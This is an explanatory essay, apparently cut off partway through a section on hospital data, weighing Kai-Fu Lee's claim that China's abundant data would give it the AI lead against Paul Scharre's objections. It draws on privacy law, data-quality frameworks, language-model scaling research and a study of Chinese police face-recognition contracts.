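# Does China's abundance of data give it the lead in AI? Paul Scharre's case against Kai-Fu Lee's claim

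## Why did Kai-Fu Lee say that China's data would give it the lead?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use learn from examples, called training data. A country or company has a data advantage if it can build better AI because it has more, better or more usable training data than a rival. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned investor, argued that China had a large data advantage over the United States and would overtake it largely for that reason. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre agreed that the two countries compete over data but denied that a large population settles who wins.

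Lee had worked in both the American and Chinese technology industries. Born in Taiwan and schooled in Tennessee, he wrote a doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Apple, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and ran Google's Chinese business, according to a profile in The Wire China. In 2009 he founded the venture capital firm now called Sinovation Ventures, which invests mostly in Chinese start-ups, so he also had a financial interest in his claim about China. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) pointed to that interest but did not question Lee's integrity.

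### How a machine learns from examples

Early AI researchers tried to write down intelligence as rules. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) recalled visiting Doug Lenat, who had hired hundreds of people to type in everything they knew about the world, down to the number of petals on each kind of flower. There were too many rules, and they interacted in too many ways.

Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. The system begins as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers give it an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and compare its output with the right answer, "cat", which is called the example's label. A procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these steps, the function usually gives the right answer for photographs that weren't among its examples. People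 have to label photographs by hand, but a bank loan gets its label when the borrower repays or defaults.

Deep learning, which passes each example through many layers of such calculations, needs far more examples than a person does. Lee wrote that people can learn to recognise faces from a few hundred examples, while a deep network needs billions to become proficient. He had seen the method stall in the 1980s. In hindsight he blamed a shortage of data and computing power, since researchers had already invented most of the technology. This experience partly explains why he later put so much weight on data.

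A large language model learns in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The system receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the token that actually comes next is the right answer. A token is the unit in which developers count text, usually a word or part of a word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large body of general text. The finished model can do many different tasks, while each of the systems Lee had in mind in 2018 did only one. A program that judged loans could not pick investments, and it learned from loan records, whereas a language model learns mainly from writing.

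### From discovery to implementation

Lee's first premise was that the main scientific work in AI was largely done. In *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, he wrote that deep learning had moved AI from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, in which people apply a known method to one problem after another. He compared this shift to the spread of electricity. By his count, the field had seen one true breakthrough in sixty years, and he saw no reason to expect another soon.

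If that is right, brilliant researchers lose much of their value. Lee said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that most practitioners already know the algorithms, and that speed, execution, capital and access to data are what matter. He readily conceded that America leads in research. Summarising his book in *Data Sheet—How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Pressman and Chandler (2018) wrote that engineers in the new era "need only be competent, not geniuses", and that data matters most. In passages quoted by SuperSummary, Lee said that besides data, an AI superpower needs tenacious entrepreneurs, trained AI scientists and a supportive government.

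The second premise was that more data makes a better product. "There is no data like more data," Lee told a conference in Singapore, as Asia House reported. In his lecture slides, *The Era of AI* (2020), he describes this as a loop. More data improves the product, which attracts more users. They bring in revenue, which pays for more scientists and machines, and they generate more data, which starts the loop again. One slide ends with the equation "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI".

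In that equation, Lee moves rather quickly from companies to countries. In the loop, one firm uses its own customers' records to improve one product. For a country to gain in the same way, the data must either reach the many firms that could use it or be held by a few firms that use it well. Lee mostly assumed the latter, with companies such as Tencent and Alibaba in mind.

### Users, phones and payments

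The third premise was that China had more data, and here Lee offered numbers. China had more than 800 million internet users in 2018. Pressman and Chandler called that about three times the population of the United States, though two and a half times is closer. The slides give China three times as many mobile internet users as the United States, ten times as many food deliveries, fifty times the value of mobile payments and 300 times as many rides on shared bicycles. Mobile payments in China came to $18.8 trillion in 2017, against a gross domestic product of $12.9 trillion. (The total can exceed the size of the economy because it counts the same money each time it changes hands.)

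The later ratios matter more to the argument than the first, because they concern behavioural data, or records of what people do. They imply that a Chinese user leaves much more of this data than an American one. Lee was already looking beyond the number of users in 2018, when IEEE Spectrum asked him whether Tencent really had more data than Google. He answered with three measures. The first was the number of users, where Google was probably ahead because it operates across the world. The second was how alike the users are, since data from Estonia may not help Google in India. The third was how much a company knows about each person, and Lee thought Tencent was far ahead there. Its app WeChat combined messaging, payments, taxis, food orders and much else, and took up half of the average Chinese user's time online.

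Lee's favourite example was payments. In an interview with CBBC Focus, the magazine of the China-Britain Business Council, he said that Tencent and Alibaba together had over a hundred times more payment data than PayPal, and probably ten times more than Mastercard or Visa. The PayPal comparison exaggerates China's advantage, because Americans pay mostly by card and card payments leave records too. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee, who had worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, put Visa's transactions on a similar scale to WeChat Pay's and judged China's advantage in financial data "modest or non-existent". McAfee gave no counts, and Lee was not certain of his figure for the card companies. But if McAfee is roughly right about Visa, Tencent and Alibaba together would have closer to two or three times Visa's payment data than ten. McAfee also noted that two companies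 hold the Chinese records, which limits their use to anyone else.

Lee also said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that data was easier to collect in China because most users there would trade some privacy for convenience. But he told CBBC Focus that selling personal data was a crime in China, and that he expected the country to adopt a weaker version of Europe's data protection law.

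Lee sorted AI products into four "waves", and in the McKinsey interview he judged the two countries separately on each.

| Kind of AI | What it learns from | Lee's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet AI, such as recommendations and advertising | Clicks, purchases and viewing habits, which users label as they browse | United States ahead, Chinese companies catching up |
| Business AI, such as loan decisions | Companies' own records | United States well ahead, probably for five years or longer |
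| Perception AI, such as face recognition and voice assistants | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | China will lead |
| Autonomous AI, such as driverless cars and robots | Sensor records of machines moving about in the world | 50-50 |

This scorecard is more cautious than the book's reputation suggests. Its entry for business AI is especially hard to reconcile with the simple claim that China's data would give it the lead. Lee said the United States led there because most Chinese business data was not yet fully digitised, structured or stored in a usable way. He also said, in CBS News' *What data does China have on its citizens?*, that the data the Chinese government holds on its citizens is "too large and too raw" for AI. Still, he expected China to catch up with the United States overall within five years.

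### From refinery to oil field

Lee's best-known sentence compares data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. The comparison of data to oil was already twelve years old when Lee used it. The British mathematician Clive Humby titled a 2006 speech to an advertisers' conference "Data is the new oil", according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The University of Sheffield, where Humby is a visiting professor, describes his comparison in *Clive Humby* as being about the work of refining and distilling data until a business can use it.

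At a forum in September 2018, Lee compared China's advantage in data to Saudi Arabia's in crude oil, as Gao and Wu (2018) reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*. Saudi Arabia owes its place in the oil trade mainly to its reserves, so Lee's comparison turned a remark about refining data into a claim about how much data China has. He acknowledged the work of refining elsewhere, telling IEEE Spectrum that entrepreneurs do "very hard, dirty, ugly work" and that nobody simply hands them the data. The slogan left out that work and also suggested that data is fungible, with one unit as good as another. Scharre's objections begin with that second point.

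When someone at the Singapore conference asked Lee what the next big breakthrough might be, he suggested fully self-driving cars, and then a way to train AI with less data, which "would also neutralise China's advantage". This follows from his premises, because a large stock of data is worth much less once a rival can manage with a small one.

Google's DeepMind laboratory had beaten the best players of the board game Go with a program called AlphaGo. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee mentioned a version that learned the game with no human knowledge. It produced its own examples by playing against itself, an early but limited success for what developers now call synthetic data. Go suits the method unusually well because a computer can play out a game and determine who won. A computer can't determine what a shopper in Chengdu wants for dinner in the same way, so Lee could reasonably regard the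 result as a breakthrough and still believe that companies would need records of real people.

### What Lee has said since

Lee held to the argument for several years. *COVID gave China an edge in A.I. battle against the U.S.* (McGregor, 2020) quotes him as saying in October 2020 that "China has more data than anyone else." By April 2023 he had qualified it. In *AI Superpowers* (Evdaimon, 2023), an interview by a former colleague that borrows the title of Lee's book, he stood by the comparison of data to oil and said that Chinese people still spent more hours a day in mobile apps than Americans. But he also said that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. Regulators had stopped the largest apps from taking over or killing off smaller rivals, and a new privacy law was about as far-reaching as those in Europe and the United States. He still thought data was easier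 to gather in China in some sectors, such as healthcare.

Lee's position changed more in December 2025, in a talk for Stanford University, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025). When the moderator asked about the quality of Chinese data, Lee replied that it depends on the type. He said the United States has a huge amount of data for training large language models, "perhaps even larger" than China's, because the text has to meet a certain standard. He said China's advantage lies in what he called closed-loop data, where an app records what its users do, learns from it and improves. His main example was ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which developed its recommendations through that cycle.

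Lee added that this was the kind of data he had meant in the book. His examples support him, since takeaway meals, bicycles and phone payments all produce data through consumer apps. But in 2018 he forecast that China would lead in AI as a whole, including cameras and vehicles. Language models have since become the centre of the field, and he now grants that the United States is at least China's equal in data for them. In the same talk he described transformers, the network design behind language models, as a breakthrough, and said China's large companies fell behind because they hesitated to spend money on it. Such a breakthrough is hard to reconcile with the idea that the era of discovery had already ended.

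By November 2026 Lee attributed China's position to how its companies worked rather than to its data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reported his estimate that China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, were six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. Lee credited companies that build competitive models with fewer resources and care more about profit than about winning a race. He said the United States remained "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

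Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, approaches the question from defence policy. Much of *Four Battlegrounds* concerns military power and surveillance, including simulated war games and the Chinese companies that work with the state to track people. The book appeared in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, so he must have written most of it before language models dominated the debate. His four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions, by which he means the organisations that put AI to use in an economy, a society and an army. Scharre keeps the comparison of data with coal and oil, but restores Humby's condition that somebody must collect and refine the data.

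## What does Scharre say against the Chinese data advantage?

Scharre accepts the facts Lee started from. China has more internet users than the United States or Europe, and the Communist Party can collect data on its citizens with few restrictions. But he told James Lindsay in a 2023 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, that these are "not the right metrics". He argued that the relevant measure is how many users each company has, and that Chinese companies don't share the party's freedom to collect data. He added that data isn't fungible, so a large stock of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another. Scharre also argues in his book *Four Battlegrounds* that the quality of data matters more than the quantity, according to Siddarth's (2023) review, *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*.

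### Companies' users and a country's population

A company can usually train its systems only on records that it holds or can buy, so Scharre compares companies rather than countries. In 2023, Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion users worldwide, while WeChat had 1.2 billion. Apart from TikTok, he said, Chinese companies had struggled to win customers abroad.

Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at the think tank MacroPolo, had drawn the same contrast four years earlier. His *Much Ado About Data* (MacroPolo, 2019) put Facebook at 2.3 billion users and WeChat at 1.1 billion. He wrote that Chinese companies can grow very fast on domestic users alone, but that American companies can eventually grow larger because they draw most of their users from other countries.

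WeChat now seems to have little room to grow. For the third quarter of 2026, Tencent reported 1.449 billion monthly accounts for WeChat and its mainland Chinese version together, only 2% more than a year earlier. That is roughly one account for every person in China, but well below what Facebook and YouTube each had in 2023.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT, the leading American chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, as the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported in December, citing Bloomberg. Few of these people can be in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. Tencent reports more than ten million daily users for WorkBuddy, which it believes is the largest AI application in China by tokens processed, though another Chinese chatbot may well have more users. The token count is a poor guide to how much Tencent learns about people. WorkBuddy processes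 more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or around ten million per user, and most of that must be text that the program reads and writes as it works, since nobody types that much.

User numbers don't measure how much a company knows about each person, which Sheehan called depth. He judged China ahead on depth. People in Chinese cities do far more of their daily business through their phones, so companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan collect data on bicycle trips, meals and appointments. American companies know a lot about what their users search for and "like", but less about what they do offline. A company can better predict someone's next purchase if it knows what they eat, what they pay for and where they travel.

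Lee had already made this point about Tencent and Google. Scharre's figures therefore refute the slogan about population, but they don't address Lee's more careful claim about how detailed the data is.

They are also hard to reconcile with Scharre's own view that data isn't fungible. Adding Facebook's users in Brazil, India and the United States into one total makes sense only if records from one country help the company serve customers in another. Sometimes they do, but a Brazilian's clicks probably reveal little about what to recommend to someone in Ohio. A global user base more certainly provides variety, which is most valuable to a company that wants to sell its products in many countries. TikTok gave a Chinese company some of that variety too. Sheehan expected similar successes to narrow the American lead, and he expected Apple's mobile payments and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to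 give American companies more depth.

### What Chinese companies may collect

Scharre said that the Chinese Communist Party had been quick to regulate how companies use personal data, although many people assume that Chinese companies are as free to use it as the state is. The party was responding partly to a series of privacy scandals, but it also "doesn't want anyone else to have the same spying powers", he told the Council on Foreign Relations.

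China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in November 2021. It requires a company to have a legal ground for handling personal information. For most consumer apps this means informed consent, which the user can later withdraw. The company may collect only what its stated purpose requires. It needs separate consent to handle sensitive information, including data on faces, health, finances and movements, and to pass personal information to another company. Users can demand a copy of their data or its deletion, and can turn off recommendations and advertising based on their personal characteristics. In serious cases regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

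The law also covers government bodies, but much more loosely. They don't need consent to collect people's data when carrying out their legal duties, and they don't have to tell people about the collection if doing so would hinder those duties.

The United States has no general federal data privacy law. Scharre said that Americans had "basically acquiesced" while companies gathered their personal data. He slightly overstated the point when he said the country had no federal data privacy regulations, because federal rules cover some areas, such as medical records and young children's data. California and other states also have general privacy laws. But a bill for a general federal law was struggling to reach a vote despite support from both parties, according to a Council on Foreign Relations review of *Trafficking Data*, a book by the media scholar Aynne Kokas.

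So Chinese companies face the stricter rules on paper, but it is less clear how much training data they lose as a result. A person who can hardly pay for lunch without WeChat will probably agree to its terms, and Tencent can then train its recommendations on what that person does. The requirement for separate consent before sharing data is likely to matter more, because it makes it harder for companies to pass records to one another. Lee's claim was about a whole country, and a country's data can work as one large stock only if companies share it.

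Pottinger and Feith, critics of Beijing who both worked on China policy in the first Trump administration, instead describe the same legislation as part of a framework for making large collections of data serve the party's strategic interests. They point out that laws implemented in 2017 had already asserted the party's power to obtain private data from Chinese networks, including those of Chinese companies overseas. An essay from the Hoover Institution (2023) likewise describes Chinese technology companies as increasingly integrated with the party's systems for storing and processing data.

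This is a serious worry about surveillance and espionage, but it mostly concerns data moving from companies to the state. An official's access to a company's records doesn't improve the company's training data. The company would gain if data moved the other way, as it does when companies obtain police data by contract. Siddarth's review reports that Scharre thinks China collects and can use far more data than the West, but also restricts corporate collection more tightly than the United States does. Both can be true if the first claim is about the state and the second about companies.

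Weak American rules also help Chinese companies. Kokas argued in an interview with Coda Story that Chinese companies and the Chinese government could gather data on Americans partly because the United States had no substantial rules to protect users. A Chinese app with American customers could collect their data as freely as Facebook could.

In the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, Samm Sacks, a specialist in China's digital economy at the think tank New America, called the Chinese data advantage a "myth" that helped to bolster arguments against American privacy legislation. She worried that policymakers would avoid protecting privacy for fear of falling behind China. If Scharre is right about Chinese companies, that fear is partly based on a mistake about what those companies are allowed to do.

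### Chinese faces and fighter aircraft

Scharre thought his most important objection was that data isn't fungible. Better data on Chinese faces, he said, doesn't carry over to other faces, and it certainly won't help anyone train an AI system for a fighter aircraft.

The first example follows from how face recognition works. The system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training adjusts it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce different ones. The system therefore learns the features that distinguish the people in its training photographs. If nearly all of those people are Chinese, it has very few examples from which to learn to tell Norwegians apart.

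Sheehan made this point more cautiously than Scharre, writing that a system trained on a billion Chinese faces would be excellent at recognising another Chinese face but "may struggle" in Ethiopia or Norway. His caution seems right, because some of what a network learns, such as how to find the eyes or allow for poor lighting, is useful for any face. Engineers often adapt a network trained on one set of images to a new setting by using a smaller set of images from there.

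Chinese companies may also be able to obtain the face data they lack. *How AI became 'the autocrat's new toolkit'* (2023), an excerpt from Scharre's book, describes how China became the world's leading exporter of digital authoritarianism, and Scharre told Lindsay that eighty countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology. Selling cameras doesn't by itself give a company the pictures they take, but a sales contract could let the company keep them.

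The fighter is a much stronger example, because a shopping record contains nothing about how an aircraft turns. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined the military question in *Messier than Oil* (2020), which begins by quoting Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia. The report concluded that China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations. Military systems need data from the environment where they will operate, and developers had little ability to transfer commercial data or models to them. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report, gives the example of a self-driving tank trying to cross ground full of shell holes. Records from civilian self-driving cars would not help it. The Chinese government, unlike the American one, can requisition large amounts of commercial data for military use,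 but that power helps little if the data don't suit the weapon.

Data on food deliveries cannot replace operational data, which more recent military writing also treats as something armed forces have to gather themselves. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe, for example, argue that defence ministries can and should use battlefield data to develop AI for defence.

CSET's findings about models have held up less well than its findings about data. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that the wide availability of commercial foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, creates new risks of proliferation in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. By August 2026 Scharre's own institute was describing very heavy use of GenAI.mil, the American military's platform for generative AI. CNAS (2026) judged that the department was ahead of most large private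 companies in using AI. Language models transfer between tasks far better than the systems Lee and CSET were mostly discussing, so one can summarise an intelligence report without having been trained for that job.

This weakens any general claim that civilian AI is useless to an army, but it gives little support to Lee's argument. The models that transfer so well learned mainly from text, while China's claimed advantage was in data on payments, meals and bicycle rides.

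### Why data is like oil and unlike it

Scharre said in the interview that, as far as fungibility goes, data is "not like oil at all", because one batch can't replace another. His institute's description of his book likens data to oil, but the two statements are compatible because the likeness concerns a different property: raw data, like crude oil, is of little use until somebody has worked on it.

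Refining makes this difference between oil and data larger, because work on a dataset usually ties it more closely to one purpose. A refinery turns crude oil into petrol that will run almost any petrol car. When doctors mark the tumours on a collection of scans, the scans become much better for training a system to find tumours, but no better for training one to recognise speech or judge loans.

Scharre has made his own Saudi Arabia comparison, about Taiwan, which produced 90% of the world's most advanced chips when he spoke to Lindsay. The comparison works better for chips than for data because chips are much closer to fungible than payment records are. The same chips can train a face recognition system one week and a language model the next.

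Xi Jinping also likened the "vast ocean of data" to oil in 2013, five years before Lee's book, according to Pottinger and Feith. He emphasized the means of using data as well as the amount, saying that whoever controlled the technologies for big data would have the upper hand. The Chinese government has since designated data a "factor of production" and is trying to unlock its economic value, according to the Trivium China Podcast. That policy suggests that officials in Beijing don't expect the volume of Chinese data alone to be enough.

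### Quality and quantity

Siddarth summarises the book's argument as "data quality, not quantity, reigns supreme". Quality can mean several things, and Sheehan's comparison helps by separating them. He divided data into five dimensions and judged which country was ahead on each in 2019.

| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | How many users a company gets data from | Neither | China has the larger home market, American companies the wider reach |
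| Depth | How many sides of each user's life the data record | China | Phones carry more of people's offline activity |
| Quality | Accuracy, and how well organisations structure and store the data | United States | More reliable records, and an earlier start in digitising them |
| Diversity | How varied the people and situations in the data are | United States | A mixed population and users all over the world |
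| Access | How easily governments and companies can get data from public spaces | China | Camera networks, and cities that share data with companies |

Sheehan illustrated poor accuracy with a system that warns of days with dangerous air pollution. Engineers might train it on past pollution readings and hundreds of other variables, but if those readings were false, it would learn false patterns and give bad warnings. He thought such inaccuracy was common in both public and private Chinese datasets. CEPA's *The Funhouse Mirror of Chinese Statistics* suggests that the public ones are inaccurate because Chinese institutions have incentives to inflate the figures others judge them by. Researchers in China, for instance, file patents of no commercial value because they are rewarded for the number they file. The problem probably affects official statistics much more than the behavioural data in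 Lee's argument, since a payment app records each purchase automatically.

Structuring and storing data is more ordinary work. Thousands of handwritten notes can't train a medical system until someone turns them into a consistent database of symptoms and diagnoses. According to Sheehan, American hospitals, companies and public offices had a long head start in doing this, although Beijing was spending heavily to catch up. Lee had said the same about business data.

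Preparing data is slow in the United States as well. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, claims that a typical analyst spends as much as 80% of their time finding, gaining access to and cleaning data before any analysis begins. The author checked that figure only in conversations with analysts, so it is rough, but it helps to explain why Scharre puts so much weight on institutions. Goldman and Grossman (2026) make a similar argument about armed forces in *From Data to Victory*. They think that militaries racing to deploy AI have the wrong priority and should instead build up their ability to collect and process data, turn it into models and get those models into military systems.

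Some of China's strengths in the table are smaller than they look for the same reason. Scharre said half of the world's billion surveillance cameras were in China. Cameras add to a training set only if their footage is kept. Sheehan had found in 2019 that many Chinese cameras had no AI technology, and that even those that did often couldn't store their data effectively or combine it with other systems.

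America's lead on diversity is also limited, because Chinese companies have detailed records on people with very different incomes, from the rich of Shanghai to poor farmers in Guizhou. Sheehan thought this might help them in other emerging markets, where American companies reach people but often know less about each of them.

China and the United States each lead on two of Sheehan's five dimensions and tie on the other. This is enough to reject the idea that China's population decides which country has the advantage, but it doesn't show that the United States is ahead or that quality outweighs quantity. Showing either would require weighting the dimensions, which Sheehan didn't try to do. He called his assessment "a relatively subjective one" and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring the dimensions. The South China Morning Post likewise described it as more of a framework than quantitative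 research.

In its report, CSET calls broad comparisons of countries' raw data oversimplified and proposes comparing countries one application at a time. The advantage goes to the country that first has data for that application digitised, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. By that standard, the United States could be ahead in reading medical scans while China is ahead in recognising faces on its own streets.

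## When does having more data help?

Lee's equation "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI" assumes that a system keeps improving as its training data grows. Systems usually do improve with more data, but each addition helps less than the one before. Researchers have measured this most carefully for language models, which are trained on text.

### What four times the data would buy

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

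L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B are constants that scale those two terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues put β at 0.28.

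China has about four times the population of the United States. If this gave Chinese developers four times as many tokens, the data term would shrink by about a third, to 4^−0.28 ≈ 0.68 of its former size.

The exponent, β, is probably somewhat higher. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got 0.3658. They found that the figures differed because the original paper had rounded β down from 0.2849 and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values.

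| Estimate of β | Fall in the data term with four times the data | Data needed to halve the term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues, as published) | 32% | 12 times as much |
| 0.2849 (the same, unrounded) | 33% | 11 times as much |
| 0.3658 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 40% | 7 times as much |

The data term is also a small part of the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's data term is about 0.08 of a total loss of 1.97, and quadrupling the data would lower the total by about 1.5%.

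A small reduction in loss can accompany a much larger gain in test scores. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 1.3% lower than that of Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training data. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. So a fourfold advantage in text could matter if a developer had the computing power to use it. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the model's size times the amount of data, so training the same model on four times the text takes about four times the computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with that much more computing power should instead double both the model's size and the amount of data.

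The fourfold example illustrates diminishing returns. It doesn't measure China's edge, because a country's population doesn't determine how many tokens its developers have, and the exponents apply to text rather than to payment records or images of faces. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results for text hold even when the figures for the models' sizes differ by as much as 15%.

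The formula also treats every token as equally useful, so it leaves out data quality, which Scharre emphasises. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained mostly on about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers were collecting text from the whole web and training separate programs to predict which of it would improve a model, according to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. The essay compares gains from better data with gains from better model designs, and its "naive" reading of the result is that better data work explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* says more cautiously that most of what researchers count as software progress might come from better data.

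### Reading the same text again

A developer with too little text can train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one on 178 billion tokens and the other on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model had a quarter of the data, but its loss was only 0.5% higher.

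They also fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text can replace:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new text that would do the same job. R*, estimated at about 15, is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Four passes over a text are therefore worth about as much as one pass over new text 3.7 times as long. Returns fall off very quickly after about sixteen passes, and no number of passes can be worth more than one pass over new text about sixteen times as long.

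Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimated a lower value for repeated data. They found that a token in its second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. But at about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla, the average repeated token is worth only half a new one by the fourth or fifth pass. On that estimate, four passes over 44 billion tokens would replace about 120 billion new ones, not 178 billion. With the amount of text held fixed, the best number of passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The leading models are much larger than that, so repetition may help their developers less.

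Other methods get more from each pass over the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train a model when text is scarce but computing power is not. They used only 200 million tokens, a tiny amount, and found that models trained in the ordinary way soon began to memorise the text, which made their predictions on new text worse. To remedy this, they greatly strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that makes memorising harder by pulling the model's parameters towards zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

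Together, these methods matched the best result of ordinary training with 5.17 times less data. That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited computing power, but one small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's improvement and needs little computing power to run. The researchers predict that the saving in data will persist with larger amounts of text, although nobody should be very confident about a projection from 200 million tokens to trillions.

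*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes methods like these as competing ways to use computing power once the text has run out. All of them use computing power to make up for missing data, which is awkward for China because its developers have fewer advanced chips than American developers do. A country with more text can use the same methods, so they narrow its lead but don't remove it.

Repeating data can't supply a kind of example that the data lacks. A face recognition system trained four times on the same Chinese faces still hasn't been trained on Norwegian ones. But one kind of data can sometimes substitute for another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to a model's training text could help as much as doubling the text, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language. Text seems to be more interchangeable than Scharre's example of the fighter aircraft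 suggests.

### Police cameras and shop software

The best evidence for Lee comes from face recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (*Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, 2022) asked whether Chinese companies that work for the police go on to produce more software for private customers. A company that wins a police contract may get video from street cameras, and possibly photographs labelled with names. It can use these to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next, then adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to follow its customers. An August 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

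The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's products in the official register where Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. A machine-learning program then sorted the products by intended customer, such as a government body or a business.

The researchers could not see how much data each company received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the agency was in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) whose government had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median prefecture. They classed other police contracts as data-scarce.

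Simply comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police may choose companies that were already doing well. The economists therefore used a method called triple differences, which combines three comparisons:

- They compared each company's output before and after its first police contract, which removes lasting differences between companies.
- They compared companies at different stages in the same period, which removes the general growth of Chinese AI.
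- They compared the change after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one, which removes the benefits that any police contract brings.

Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones. That difference is about 20% of what companies had typically produced before their contracts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, so it is fairly clear that there was an effect, but its size is uncertain. The companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so their extra commercial products did not come at the expense of government work.

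Something other than data could still explain the difference, and Beraja and colleagues tested several possibilities.

| Rival explanation | How they tested it |
| --- | --- |
| Better companies win the data-rich contracts | They looked for differences in output before the contract and found none, then adjusted for each company's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output |
| Data-rich contracts pay more, involve different tasks or come from richer places | They adjusted for the contract's value, its wording and local income |
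| The contract improves the company's reputation | They looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary |
| The company gains political connections | They left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and separately those in the company's home province |

The effect remained in every test. The companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets in addition to benefiting from the data itself. Adjusting for how much of this software each company had made before its contract barely changed the result.

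I would put a good deal of weight on this study as evidence that police data helps Chinese companies.

 

The study covers only one industry, though, and counts products without measuring their quality. The economists did find an effect when they repeated the analysis with only major releases, and again with video software, which needs the most data. The program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time, although stricter sorting gave similar results. The study also compares Chinese companies only with one another, so it doesn't show whether police data puts them ahead of American ones.

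Companies with data-scarce contracts also produced nearly six more commercial products over the three years, beyond the general trend. Some of that gain may reflect which kinds of companies win police work, and even a data-scarce contract brings some data. Still, the comparison suggests that the additional cameras account for only about a quarter of the gain that followed a data-rich contract.

The result fits Scharre's view that data isn't fungible, because the companies used pictures of faces to build more facial-recognition software. It also supports Lee's more careful argument about depth better than his slogan about population. The economists measured cameras per person because an algorithm learns more when it is trained on many images of the same face. However, total camera counts gave similar results, so the study doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of quantity.

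### Hospital records

China's abundance of data may matter most in health. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls data "the most underrated asymmetry" between China and the United States. A company he doesn't name told him it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, including complete patient records and more than 4,000 types of test. Graylin writes that neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable access system, but he doesn't compare their rules in detail.

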